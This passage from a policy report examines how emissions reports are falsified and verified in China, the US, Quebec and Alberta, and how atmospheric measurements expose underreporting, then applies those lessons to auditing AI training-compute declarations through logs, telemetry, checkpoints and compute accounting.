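- Some of Zhongtan Nengtou's projects had several sets of production reports and coal tests, with different values.
- Qingdao Xinuo's reports cited original test records that the power companies did not have.

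An inspector could find each of these by asking for an earlier document and comparing it with the final report. Testing fresh coal was less conclusive because it could show only whether a claimed carbon content was plausible for the plant's usual supplier, not what the plant had burnt two years before. A laboratory would also have issued a genuine result for a fake sample, so the inspectors needed to know where the sample came from and when it was taken.

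Routine verification should have caught most of this, because the two verifiers had access to the sites and a duty to examine the source documents. If SinoCarbon was deceived, as it says, that would explain why it missed a well-made forgery, but not why people who had taken no part in the verification signed its reports. The firm was prominent enough to have advised the ministry on the design of the national and provincial carbon markets.

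Verifiers also faced little risk of punishment. China had no accreditation system for them, and China Policy reports that in early 2022 the law set no penalty for third parties that committed fraud. Hou (2022), in *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*, notes that the ministry promised severe punishment but did not disclose what punishment the four firms received. China's experience supports Chen and Li's view in *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations* that third-party verification tends to be ineffective without enough oversight and support.

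### Repairs since 2022

The ministry changed the rules for power companies the same month. Its explanation, *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022), says that from April 2022 a company had to upload its fuel, electricity and production records within 40 days of the end of each month. It also had to upload a carbon test from an accredited or officially certified laboratory. The laboratory had to report the coal's energy content, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture from the same sample, so that officials could cross-check the results. This made forgery harder, because a forger would have to invent five figures consistent with one another and with the plant's usual coal.

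The explanation lists conflicts of interest that verifiers must avoid, such as having employed a manager from the power company in the previous three years. It tells provinces to be cautious about hiring the verifiers the ministry had named, but does not ban them.

In June 2022 the ministry lowered the default by 8.1%, to 0.03085 tC/GJ. For the plant in the example, this cuts the gain from forging a value of 0.025 by about a third, from CNY 47.1 million to CNY 32.2 million, which is still a large incentive.

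Fines for falsifying data used to be between CNY 10,000 and CNY 30,000, and Climate Cooperation China reports that a company in Anhui paid CNY 20,000. According to Dünnenberger and colleagues, regulations in force since May 2024 set fines of five to ten times the illegal gains, with minimum fines where the gains are small or unknown. Under these rules, the plant in the example would face a fine of CNY 161 million to CNY 322 million. A fine of five times the gain makes the fraud unprofitable if the chance of detection is above one in five.

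The State Council revised the regulations again in August 2026. China Daily's *Noncompliant emitting entities face stiffer fines* (2026) describes a fixed fine of CNY 1 million to CNY 5 million for failing to surrender allowances, followed by a penalty linked to the market price if the company still doesn't comply. These penalties apply to companies that miss the deadline, whether or not their emissions reports are honest.

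A second change, to the fines for obstructing an inspection, matters more for fraud. China Daily's *Strict penalties show country's commitment to emissions cuts* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the minimum fine rose from CNY 20,000 to CNY 50,000 and that managers can now be fined personally. The maximum for the company stayed at CNY 200,000. An operator facing a CNY 161 million fine for forged tests might therefore prefer to keep inspectors out, unless the authorities can force it to comply in other ways.

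### Whether the repairs worked

Dünnenberger and colleagues report that data fraud has become much harder, but their evidence is an interview with one representative of a development organisation. The representative also said that most remaining errors come from operators who don't know how to calculate or report their data.

The Chongqing environment bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报* covers the monthly uploads of 32 power companies. In 2024 the city's technical reviewers found 286 problems and sent submissions back 203 times, mainly because supporting documents were missing or did not match the reported figures. District officials, who check submissions first, had found 65 problems. In January and February they found one, while the city's reviewers found 75, according to the bureau's *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*.

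A mismatch between a figure and its supporting document can now be found within weeks, whereas inspectors in late 2021 were checking emissions from 2019 and 2020. The Chongqing figures don't show how many of the mismatches were attempts to cheat. Comparing figures with documents also wouldn't catch a careful forger, who would upload a scan of a forged test report that matched the false figure.

China's carbon market became much larger when it added steel, cement and aluminium smelting in 2025. Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) puts its coverage at 3,680 emitters and about 8.3 billion tonnes of CO2. Many of the new companies have little experience of reporting emissions, so errors could rise even if fraud falls.

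### Why earlier research found no fraud

Before launching its national emissions trading system, China tested trading in several cities and provinces. Researchers compared the emissions that companies reported with the verified figures in two of these pilot markets. In Beijing, the average gap among 403 organisations fell from 17% for 2012 to 4% for 2014 and 2015. In Hubei, the gap was 6% in 2014 and 5% in 2015, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

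A study of 1,612 verification reports from Beijing found no evidence of deliberate misreporting. The average number of errors per organisation fell from 3.7 for 2012 to 1.9 for 2015. Errors from carelessness or misunderstood rules fell most, which suggests that companies were learning. From the 2015 reports onwards, companies had to pay for verification, which Beijing had previously funded, but they did not move to more lenient verifiers.

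These results are good evidence that many early discrepancies were honest mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about fraud, because the method detects only disagreements between a company and its verifier. If a company forged a coal test and the verifier accepted it, the method would show no discrepancy, and the same would have been true of Qingdao Xinuo's approvals.

Zhang Xiliang, who led the expert committee that designed the national market, also attributed many of the later problems to inexperience. He told China Policy that exploiting loopholes in the rules on coal data was legal and should not be called fraud. He may well be right about many companies, but preparing fake samples goes beyond exploiting a loophole.

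### Few known cases in the EU

The best-known crimes in the EU ETS involved trading rather than emissions data. Criminals evaded value-added tax on allowances in 2008 and 2009, and hackers stole allowances from registry accounts in 2011. Known cases of understated emissions are less dramatic. In *Nordzucker*, the penalty dispute described earlier, the German regulator found that a sugar company had understated its emissions in a report that a verifier had already approved. Dünnenberger and colleagues mention only that inconsistencies occasionally arise, again citing one expert.

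A low number of cases is hard to interpret. If *n* plants report, a share *f* of them cheat, and the authorities catch a share *q* of the cheats, the number of known cases is

$$\text{Cases} = n \times f \times q$$

Ten cases of fraud among 10,000 plants could mean that 0.1% cheat and all get caught, or that 2% cheat and only one in twenty gets caught. The EU probably has less of the crude fraud found in China, because it has accredited verifiers and approved monitoring plans, which China lacked or had only in a weaker form in 2021. But a 2015 European Court of Auditors report on the second phase of the EU's emissions trading system criticised weaknesses in member states' checks, and a regulator that rarely examines original records would find few forgeries.

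The Chinese figures are ambiguous in the same way. Climate Cooperation China reports that Shanxi province penalised four of its 63 companies for the first compliance period, while Anhui penalised one of 69. The difference may reflect more cheating in Shanxi or closer checks by its officials. The national inspection teams concentrated on consultancies, verifiers and their clients, so their findings don't show how common fraud was nationally either.

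A regulator could tell the two explanations apart by examining original records at randomly chosen plants. If it checked 300 plants and found no fraud, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% had cheated, provided its inspectors would have recognised a forgery. This sampling would not work for training compute, since there may be fewer than 300 relevant runs. A compute regulator would have to examine the records of nearly every run close to a threshold.

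### What takes the place of the coal sample

A coal sample is useful because an inspector can test it again and compare the result with the company's report. For a training run, several records would have to share this job:

| Record | What it shows | Who should hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs, from the software that assigns chips to jobs | Which chips worked on the run, and when | The cloud company, or an independent custodian if the developer owns the chips |
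| Chip telemetry: readings of activity, power use and temperature | How hard the chips worked | The same |
| Checkpoints and the training data between them | Whether rerunning part of the work gives the same result | The developer, with their hashes held by the regulator |
| Invoices for chips and electricity | Whether payments match the declared period | The supplier |

Checkpoints are the closest equivalent of coal samples, since a verifier can use them to repeat some of the training. Like a coal sample, a checkpoint needs a reliable date and origin. The scheduler logs provide these, and a verifier could also use them to catch a developer that trained for 20 days but declared 16. Invoices are useful mainly because the developer doesn't write them.

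Telemetry would let a regulator copy China's rule about testing several properties of the same sample. A developer that changed the activity readings for a day would also have to change the power, temperature and network readings for thousands of chips to match, and include believable faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, or about eight a day. A 16-day log from a cluster of similar size would normally contain over a hundred, so a log with none, or with the same faults every day, would warrant further checks.

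Storage costs do not justify discarding these records. One 100-byte reading per minute from each of the 16,000 chips in the invented run comes to about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A checkpoint complete enough to resume training a 200-billion-parameter model might take 3 terabytes, but the developer could keep one for each day of the run at little expense.

It is harder to keep the records accurate without giving competitors or officials access to trade secrets. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (2020) proposes that companies keep detailed emissions data in a tamper-proof store on their own premises. A random draw, which all parties can check, selects companies for inspection, and the others' data stay private. A developer could store its telemetry in the same way. This would prevent it from changing readings once they were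 stored, but not from entering false ones, so the regulator would still need the cloud company's logs or the electricity supplier's bills to check them.

A regulator should also set record-keeping rules before developers start training. The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so some will have to calculate the compute of runs they finished years earlier. Those who no longer have their logs are in the same position as the Chinese power companies that had no coal samples. Counting these runs at the chips' peak rate would give their developers a strong reason to invent the missing logs. For these older models, it would be safer to make a cautious estimate from the model's size and training data, and to apply the stricter peak-rate default only to runs that start after the record-keeping rules are in force.

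Annex XI of the AI Act does not list the logs behind a compute figure, so the Commission would have to ask for them. A developer that refused would face the same maximum fine as for breaching its other duties, whereas a Chinese power company faces a lower maximum fine for obstructing an investigation than for the offence it is hiding.

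## Checks by the regulator itself

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks emissions reports itself and doesn't require firms to hire a verifier. Under its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, thousands of firms certify their own reports, and EPA tests the figures by computer and asks firms about any that look wrong. This is the main alternative to the EU's use of accredited verifiers, although EPA has proposed abolishing most of the program.

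### How the US program works

The program mainly covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, along with suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases and sites that store CO2 underground. According to the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, about 8,200 of them report each year. They normally file by 31 March for the previous calendar year and must use the calculation methods in the regulation. A named representative signs each report and is legally responsible for it.

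EPA then looks for five main kinds of problem:

| Test | What EPA compares | Invented example for a gas-fired power station |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The report with the list of required entries | A boiler has no fuel data |
| Range | Each figure with plausible limits | The emission factor is 5.61 tonnes per terajoule instead of 56.1 |
| Internal arithmetic | The reported total with EPA's own calculation from the inputs | The inputs give 500,000 tonnes, but the report gives 50,000 |
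| Change over time | This year's figures with earlier ones | Emissions fall by 40% while output stays the same |
| Other data | The report with a separate set of records | Emissions are 30% below those in the station's hourly records |

If EPA finds a possible error, it notifies the firm, which must either explain why the figure is right or correct it and resubmit the report. EPA usually publishes the data seven to eight months after the deadline.

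Tests like these also flag correct figures. If each of 50 independent tests wrongly flagged 1% of reports, about 40% of reports would trigger at least one false alarm. With 8,200 reports, EPA would face more than 3,200 unnecessary queries. The Federal Register notice gives neither the number of tests EPA runs nor the share of reports it queries, so it is hard to judge how strict the tests are.

EPA's software can test figures that firms consider trade secrets, such as production volumes, without keeping them. A firm enters the figures, and the software calculates the emissions and runs the tests. The firm must keep its own copy of the figures in case EPA asks for it.

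### Why EPA rejected outside verifiers in 2009

EPA considered requiring outside verification when it wrote the program's rules in 2009. It decided that its own staff could check all the reports more consistently, as they already did for power plants, and publish the data sooner. Outside verification would have needed an accreditation system, rules on conflicts of interest and enough qualified verifiers to start work almost immediately.

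Third-party verification would also have cost firms more, because each would have had to pay a verifier, whereas EPA pays for its own checks. At an assumed $10,000 per report, verifying 8,200 reports would cost firms $82 million a year. If EPA employed 50 reviewers at $200,000 each, including overheads, its checks would cost $10 million a year. But EPA's checks would be much less thorough, since a reviewer at a desk doesn't inspect the meters or interview the staff who read them.

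Another advantage of EPA's approach is that the agency can compare a cement works with every other cement works in the program, while a verifier sees only its own clients. But the program puts no price on emissions, so firms have less reason to understate them than operators in the EU ETS do. The program's record is therefore weak evidence that electronic tests would be enough where reporting a lower figure saves money or avoids legal duties.

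### Annual totals and hourly records

US power plants covered by Part 75, the rules for stack measurement, face a price on some of their emissions, notably sulphur dioxide. Every quarter, their operators check a file of hourly data for errors with EPA's software and then submit it to EPA.

Hourly data make the tests far more sensitive. The power station in the earlier example lost about two weeks of gas readings and reported 480,000 tonnes instead of 500,000. Its annual total would be 4% too low, which could easily pass as a normal change from the previous year. In hourly data, the same mistake would appear as two weeks in which the station generated electricity without burning any gas.

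Quarterly files also let EPA ask questions while the operator can still find the answers. An expert interviewed by Dünnenberger and colleagues warns that data missing by the time of verification cannot be reconstructed. Even a quarterly report on a 16-day training run could arrive after the developer has deleted its detailed logs.

### Second checks in Quebec and Alberta

A regulator can also check reports after an outside verifier has approved them. Quebec does this for all of the roughly 130 emitters in its carbon market. The emitters report by 1 June, and officials told Dünnenberger and colleagues that checking the reports takes most of June and July and is their biggest operational burden.

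The officials still find errors in verified reports, partly because of the limits on what verifiers examine. Verifiers check only emissions that count towards the carbon market, so they ignore CO2 from biomass, and officials regularly find mistakes there. Other common errors include:

- showing documents to the verifier without entering them in the government's database
- using the wrong units
- measuring natural gas at the wrong reference temperature

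The last of these is easy to miss. Gas expands as it warms, so a cubic metre at 15°C contains about 1.7% more gas than a cubic metre at 20°C. Some gas distributors use the US and Canadian federal reference temperature, which differs from Quebec's, so their figures may be consistent with one another but wrong under Quebec's rules. The officials say finding such errors takes engineering judgement and close knowledge of local industry.

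Alberta rechecks only a small sample of reports, but its officials also review verifiers' working papers, because some verifiers still do better work than others. An Alberta official told Dünnenberger and colleagues that most breaches are simple mistakes, and that some errors cost the emitter money. Alberta usually just asks for a corrected report and uses harsher measures only when it finds intent to provide false information.

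This evidence comes from interviews with the officials who run the checks, and they may tend to emphasise the checks' value. It still suggests that verification and the regulator's own checks catch different errors. Quebec's approach would suit compute audits because a regulator that receives about ten reports a year could recheck all of them.

### How EPA can stop its own program

Congress called for emissions reporting in its spending law for 2008, but EPA wrote the detailed rules, mostly under a general power to collect information. EPA can therefore try to repeal them without a new law. On 16 September 2025, it proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it proposed to exempt local gas distributors permanently and suspend reporting by everyone else until 2034. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse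 Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) claims that the program has "no material impact on the agency’s core mission" of improving health and the environment.

Many of the firms that have to report disagree with the repeal. According to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026), businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the program. They use it to meet foreign governments' requirements and to show that their products have low emissions.

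EPA has also delayed reporting while it considers the repeal. In early 2025, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, accused EPA of closing the reporting portal for over a month without explanation, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA’s Delay to Greenhouse Gas Reporting Deadline Draws Challenge* (2025) reports. The deadlines have since moved as follows:

| Year of emissions | Original deadline | Latest deadline |
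|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 30 May 2025 |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 10 March 2027, after a first extension to 30 October 2026 |
| 2026 | 31 March 2027 | Unchanged |

EPA announced the extension to March 2027 on its reporting portal in October 2026. It said firms needed time to prepare their reports and that it needed time to consider comments on the repeal. The National Law Review adds that EPA did not have its reporting software ready for the October deadline. Since January 2025, EPA has lost nearly a quarter of its workforce and reorganised the office that runs the program.

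On 22 October 2026, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project asked a federal appeals court to overturn the latest extension. They had challenged the previous extension in April, and EPA asked the court to put that case on hold, according to the Climate Litigation Database. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, reportedly said in October that the agency had not yet settled the scope of its final rule. The duty to report therefore still exists, but EPA may not receive any 2025 data until March 2027. By then, the earliest readings will be more than two years old, and firms may struggle to answer questions about them.

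At least nine state programs draw on the federal program's rules. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities could become obsolete because they refer to whatever federal version is in force. California avoided this problem by adopting versions with fixed dates. Colorado had relied on EPA's software, but when the software was not ready, the state produced its own workbooks and reporting form and kept its October deadline.

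Outside verifiers would not fully protect a program from this kind of interference, since they have little to verify if the regulator stops demanding reports. The EU ETS is harder to stop partly because its main duties are set in legislation and each member state has its own regulator. A compute law could similarly set the reporting deadlines itself and let developers file a simple spreadsheet if the regulator's software is unavailable. It could also require developers to keep their logs during any delay.

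### Electronic tests for compute reports

A compute regulator could adopt most of EPA's tests, but it would have too few developers and too little history to work out what is normal. It could start with limits that come from the hardware and the arithmetic:

| Test | Version for a training run | Mistake it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every phase of training has a cluster, dates and a method of calculation | A forgotten fine-tuning phase |
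| Range | The peak rate matches the chip maker's data sheet for the number format used | Use of the H100's higher peak rate, which assumes that half the parameters are zero |
| Internal arithmetic | The number of chips multiplied by the running time equals the reported chip-hours | Idle time deducted twice |
| Change during the run | The number of tokens processed per chip-hour stays roughly steady | A missing or duplicated day of logs |
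| Other data | The reported chip-hours match the cloud company's bill | A cluster left out of the report |

The arithmetic test would catch the double deduction described earlier. The hypothetical run took 6.14 million chip-hours, but a developer that counted only the 14.4 active days would report 5.53 million. The software could then send the developer a query about the missing 10% and whether the utilisation figure already allowed for idle time.

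Hourly records would partly make up for the lack of earlier years' data, because a 16-day run provides 384 hours to compare. If the model has 200 billion parameters, the run processes about 1.2 million tokens per chip-hour. A day on which this fell to 900,000 would need an explanation, such as a series of chip failures. Deliberate changes to the training method could also cause a drop, so the regulator should ask about it rather than treat it as proof of an error.

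A compute regulator could also use much stricter tests than EPA because, with so few reports, it could handle a higher rate of false alarms. A 40% false alarm rate would mean over 3,200 unnecessary queries for EPA but only about four for a regulator with ten reports. The regulator could also copy EPA's method for protecting trade secrets by giving developers software that checks parameter and token counts without storing them. For runs close to a threshold, someone would still have to inspect the actual inputs.

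### Lies that pass every test

These tests are much better at finding mistakes than deliberate fraud. A mistake usually affects only one figure, which then contradicts the others, but a careful liar changes all the figures so that they agree.

The developer in the earlier example, which trains for 20 days and reports 16, can also understate its token count so that both methods of calculation agree. If it cuts the last four days from its logs as well, the report has no gaps, and even the hourly records look natural because the remaining 16 days are genuine. More tests of the same report would not reveal the missing days.

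The regulator is more likely to find the missing days if it compares the report with something the developer can't easily change, such as the cloud company's bill or the released model. The released model's parameters come from the end of the 20-day run. If the developer submits a hash of the parameters from day 16, it won't match the released model's hash, and the developer would have to explain the difference. If the developer submits a hash from day 20 and claims it dates from day 16, the hashes will match, but a verifier who reruns the last declared stretch of training should get a different result.

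Software that checks a report before submission can help a developer understate its compute. If the software warns developers when utilisation is below 20%, a dishonest developer will learn to enter 21%. A regulator should therefore publish the tests that catch typing errors and missing entries, but keep its comparisons with outside records confidential until the developer has filed its report.

The direction of errors can also be a sign of fraud. Honest mistakes should sometimes raise the total, as they do in Alberta. Suppose a regulator found 12 independent errors in a developer's reports, and 11 of them lowered its reported compute. If errors in both directions were equally likely, the chance of 11 or more lowering it would be only about 0.3%. That result would justify a closer inspection, but it would not prove fraud, since a misunderstanding of the rules could push many figures the same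 way.

### Staff for a compute regulator

If the regulator reviewed ten reports a year and spent 200 hours on each, the work would take 2,000 hours, or little more than one full-time job. However, one person is unlikely to understand cluster operations, training software and model architecture well enough to check all three. The regulator would therefore need eight people: two specialists in each field, so that they could review each other's work, a data engineer to maintain the software, and a lawyer to handle information requests.

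That is a small part of the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models in the EU. The team could spend its remaining time on unannounced checks and searches for undeclared runs. Recruiting would be as hard as it is for verifiers. The regulator could borrow staff for busy periods, but it would need enough permanent experts to decide whether a developer's explanation made sense.

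## Atmospheric and satellite evidence of underreporting

Scientists can check emissions reports against evidence that operators can't falsify. They measure the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, estimate how much was emitted, and compare the estimate with official figures. For several gases, the estimates have been far higher than what countries or companies reported. The method usually tests the total for a region or the whole world, so it can show that some reports are too low without identifying which ones.

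### How inverse estimation works

Inverse estimation infers emissions from measured concentrations. A station measures how far a gas rises above its background level. Researchers then use a weather-driven model to trace where the air came from and calculate how much each region's emissions would add at the station. Finally, they find the emissions that best account for the measurements.

They usually start from a prior, an earlier estimate often taken from an official inventory. For a single region, the result is

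$$\hat{x} = \frac{hy/\sigma_y^2 + x_0/\sigma_0^2}{h^2/\sigma_y^2 + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

Here *y* is the measured rise in concentration, *h* is the rise the model predicts per unit of emissions, and *x*₀ is the prior. The two *σ* terms are the uncertainties of the measurement and the prior.

Suppose an inventory lists 5,000 tonnes a year, and each 1,000 tonnes should raise the gas's concentration at the station by 2 parts per trillion. The station measures a rise of 20 parts per trillion, give or take 4, which on its own would imply 10,000 tonnes. The formula gives 7,500 tonnes if the researchers set the inventory's uncertainty at 2,000 tonnes, and 9,300 if they set it at 5,000. Researchers who trust a false inventory too much will reproduce part of its error, so careful studies repeat the calculation with different priors.

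Natural sources make the method harder to use for some gases. Plants and soils take up and release far more CO2 than industry emits, and wetlands produce methane. The method is easier to use for the industrial gases CFC-11 and HFC-23, which have practically no natural sources.

The stations also have to be in the right places. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* compares two sites in Zhejiang province with the Gosan station in South Korea and finds the Chinese sites more sensitive to emissions from several eastern provinces. Even a well-placed station can rarely test one plant's report. If two factories are 10 kilometres apart and the station is 500 kilometres away, their plumes have merged by the time they arrive, and almost any division of the total between the factories would fit the data.

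### CFC-11 and an illegal industry

CFC-11 damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, banned almost all new production from 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas to blow insulating foam. Its global emissions can be estimated without tracing the wind:

$$E = \frac{\Delta M}{\Delta t} + \frac{M}{\tau}$$

*M* is the mass of the gas in the atmosphere, and *τ* is its average lifetime there. If the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas with a lifetime of 50 years, about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been about 60,000 tonnes. Assuming a lifetime of 55 years would lower that estimate to about 51,000 tonnes, but it would lower the estimates for other years by a similar amount. A sudden rise in emissions is therefore easier to establish than their exact level.

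Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's atmospheric concentration fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in atmospheric circulation might explain up to half of the increase, but old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rest.

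*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) located much of the source using measurements from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where stations had recorded larger CFC-11 spikes when polluted air passed over them. According to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounts for 40% to 60% of the global rise. The models traced the increase mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The rest of the global rise could have come from regions without a nearby station.

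These measurements did not identify any factory. Investigators from a campaign group did that on the ground and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam manufacturers, as the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* recounts. Chinese authorities closed some illegal production plants, and by 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The emissions probably went unreported mainly because producers and users concealed them, although the atmospheric data can't show whether any officials knew.

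A related chemical, carbon tetrachloride, followed a similar pattern. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* estimates emissions of 16,000 tonnes a year between 2009 and 2016. It finds no decline in eastern China after the 2010 controls, although an estimate based on industrial activity had predicted a large fall. The uncertainty range is 9,000 to 24,000 tonnes, so modest underreporting could have gone unnoticed.

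### HFC-23 reductions missing from the air

HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and over a century each tonne causes more than 12,000 times as much warming as a tonne of CO2. China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, began programmes in 2015 to destroy HFC-23. If the programmes had worked as reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) found from air samples that emissions had instead risen, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018 (*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*).

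HFC-23 remains in the atmosphere for over two centuries, so almost everything that factories emit can still be measured. That makes the global total unusually reliable, but it doesn't explain why the total exceeds reported emissions. Plants may have falsely or mistakenly reported destroying more HFC-23 than they did, or other plants may have made HCFC-22 without reporting it. The measurements fit both explanations.

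The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has since required the countries that joined it to destroy HFC-23. Adam and colleagues (2024) found that emissions peaked in 2019 and had fallen to about 14,000 tonnes by 2023, still about five times the amount countries had reported for 2021. This discrepancy was not fixed quickly, unlike the one for CFC-11.

### Methane that the inventory missed

American oil and gas companies also emitted much more methane than official figures showed, but the evidence there points to poor estimates rather than widespread fraud. The US inventory relied heavily on emission factors, which are average leak rates for each type of equipment. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) instead measured methane downwind of individual sites and checked the results against aircraft measurements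 of whole regions. They estimated emissions of 13 million tonnes for 2015, about 60% above the inventory, and thought the inventory probably missed faults such as stuck valves and overflowing tanks.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 2.95% of the gas produced in six regions escaped, roughly three times the rate in the national inventory. Regional losses ranged from 0.75% to 9.63%. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions. An emission factor based on a small sample can easily miss those sites, even if every operator reports honestly.

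In 2024 EPA required operators to report releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour that other methods would miss, and let approved outside groups notify it of such releases. EPA has since proposed a suspension that would stop most of the industry's reporting.

### Plumes seen from satellites

Satellites can bring the test down to individual sites when a plume is large enough. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can map how much of it is in the air below. Analysts then estimate the emission rate from

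$$Q = \frac{M \times U}{L}$$

where *M* is the mass of methane in the plume, *L* is the plume's length and *U* is the effective wind speed. A plume of 500 kilograms that stretches for 1,000 metres in a wind of 2 metres per second implies 1 kilogram a second, or 3.6 tonnes an hour. A 30% error in the wind speed causes a 30% error in the result.

Duration is a larger problem for anyone checking an annual report. The same leak would release 11 tonnes if it lasted three hours and about 31,500 tonnes if it lasted all year, and a satellite may not pass again for days. Europe's TROPOMI instrument covers most of the world daily but detects individual plumes only if they are very large, on the order of ten tonnes an hour. Satellites run by the Canadian company GHGSat can detect leaks of about 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions, but only where they are pointed.

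The United Nations Environment Programme uses its Methane Alert and Response System to warn governments and companies about methane leaks detected by satellite. The main obstacle for these leaks was getting someone to act on the evidence. In 2024 the programme reported that governments and companies had responded substantively to only 1% of its alerts. By October 2025 the rate had risen to 12%.

Outside monitoring can also stop unexpectedly. The Environmental Defense Fund launched MethaneSAT in March 2024 to measure both large plumes and the combined emissions of many small sources across whole oil and gas fields. It lost contact with the satellite in June 2025, and no other satellite fully replaced MethaneSAT's ability to measure both.

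For CO2, Europe plans a group of satellites called CO2M, with the first launch expected in 2027. Each will measure areas about 2 kilometres across with a precision of around 0.7 parts per million. That is precise enough for some very large power stations, but not for the 500,000-tonne plant in the earlier examples. In a wind of 5 metres per second, the plant's plume would raise the average concentration above one such area by only about 0.1 parts per million. The 20,000 tonnes its operator left out would add 0.004 parts per million.

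### Why computing has no atmosphere

A training run releases heat, but this heat mixes with heat from every other use of electricity and does not reveal what was calculated. The nearest equivalent to the global stock of CFC-11 is the number of chips in the world multiplied by how long they were available and how fast they could run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each peaks at 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation, together they perform about 2.5 × 10^29 operations a year, enough for 25,000 training runs at the EU threshold. A 1% error in that total would equal 250 such runs. Montzka and colleagues could find 13,000 tonnes of unexpected CFC-11 because reported production was close to zero. By contrast, most computing is legal, so the uncertainty in the total would hide an undeclared run.

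A released model does leave one trace that outsiders can measure: how well it performs. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from performance to training compute, much as inverse estimation works backwards from concentrations to emissions. A well-known scaling law from 2020 relates a language model's prediction error, or loss, to its training compute:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Because the exponent is small, a 1% error in the loss changes the estimated compute by about 22%. That error alone is larger than the gap between the invented run's 8.85 × 10^24 FLOP and the EU threshold. Better training methods and distillation add much larger errors. Auditors could still spot-check a model that performs far better than its declared compute suggests, including one whose developer declared none.

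### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct test, called compute accounting, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier measures how much computing a cluster did and checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it, a method similar to the mass balance at a steelworks. The verifier must also confirm that the declarations are accurate, for instance by rerunning parts of the work, and rule out large undeclared clusters.

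In one version, electricity meters show how many chip-hours the cluster was active, and the verifier compares these with

$$\text{Chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{Declared operations}}{\text{Peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{Utilisation}}$$

At 40% utilisation, the operations declared for the hypothetical run would take 6.1 million chip-hours. If the developer hid four days of training, the meters would show another 1.5 million chip-hours that are missing from its report.

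The result depends heavily on the utilisation the verifier assumes. Suppose it assumes 40%, but the developer has secretly reached 50%. The developer could finish the declared work in 4.9 million chip-hours and use the remaining 1.2 million for another 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU threshold, with every chip-hour apparently explained. Baker and colleagues therefore advise verifiers to assume a high utilisation. But if the verifier assumed 50% and the developer achieved 40%, an honest developer could not explain 1.2 million chip-hours.

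A verifier could use other sensors to narrow the gap, either by estimating operations from each chip's power draw or by comparing the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Neither method is straightforward, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, and the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory use and temperature. Baker and colleagues list this modelling as an unsolved research problem.

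They also designed compute accounting to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Four hidden days on 16,000 chips amount to 64,000 chip-days, about half of what 2,000 chips would use in two months. A regulator checking a run near the EU threshold would need smaller margins of error than their proposal offers.

### Finding clusters nobody declared

Compute accounting misses the chip-hours of any cluster that the verifier doesn't know about. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located only 15% in specific facilities. That search covered only large facilities, and more thorough searches would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for. A training run on one-hundredth of those could cross the EU threshold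 in a month.

The chance of finding a cluster from above depends largely on its cooling equipment. The table uses their descriptions, and the times assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Equipment visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital |
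| 100 | 0.1 MW | 7.9 years | Ordinary air conditioning |

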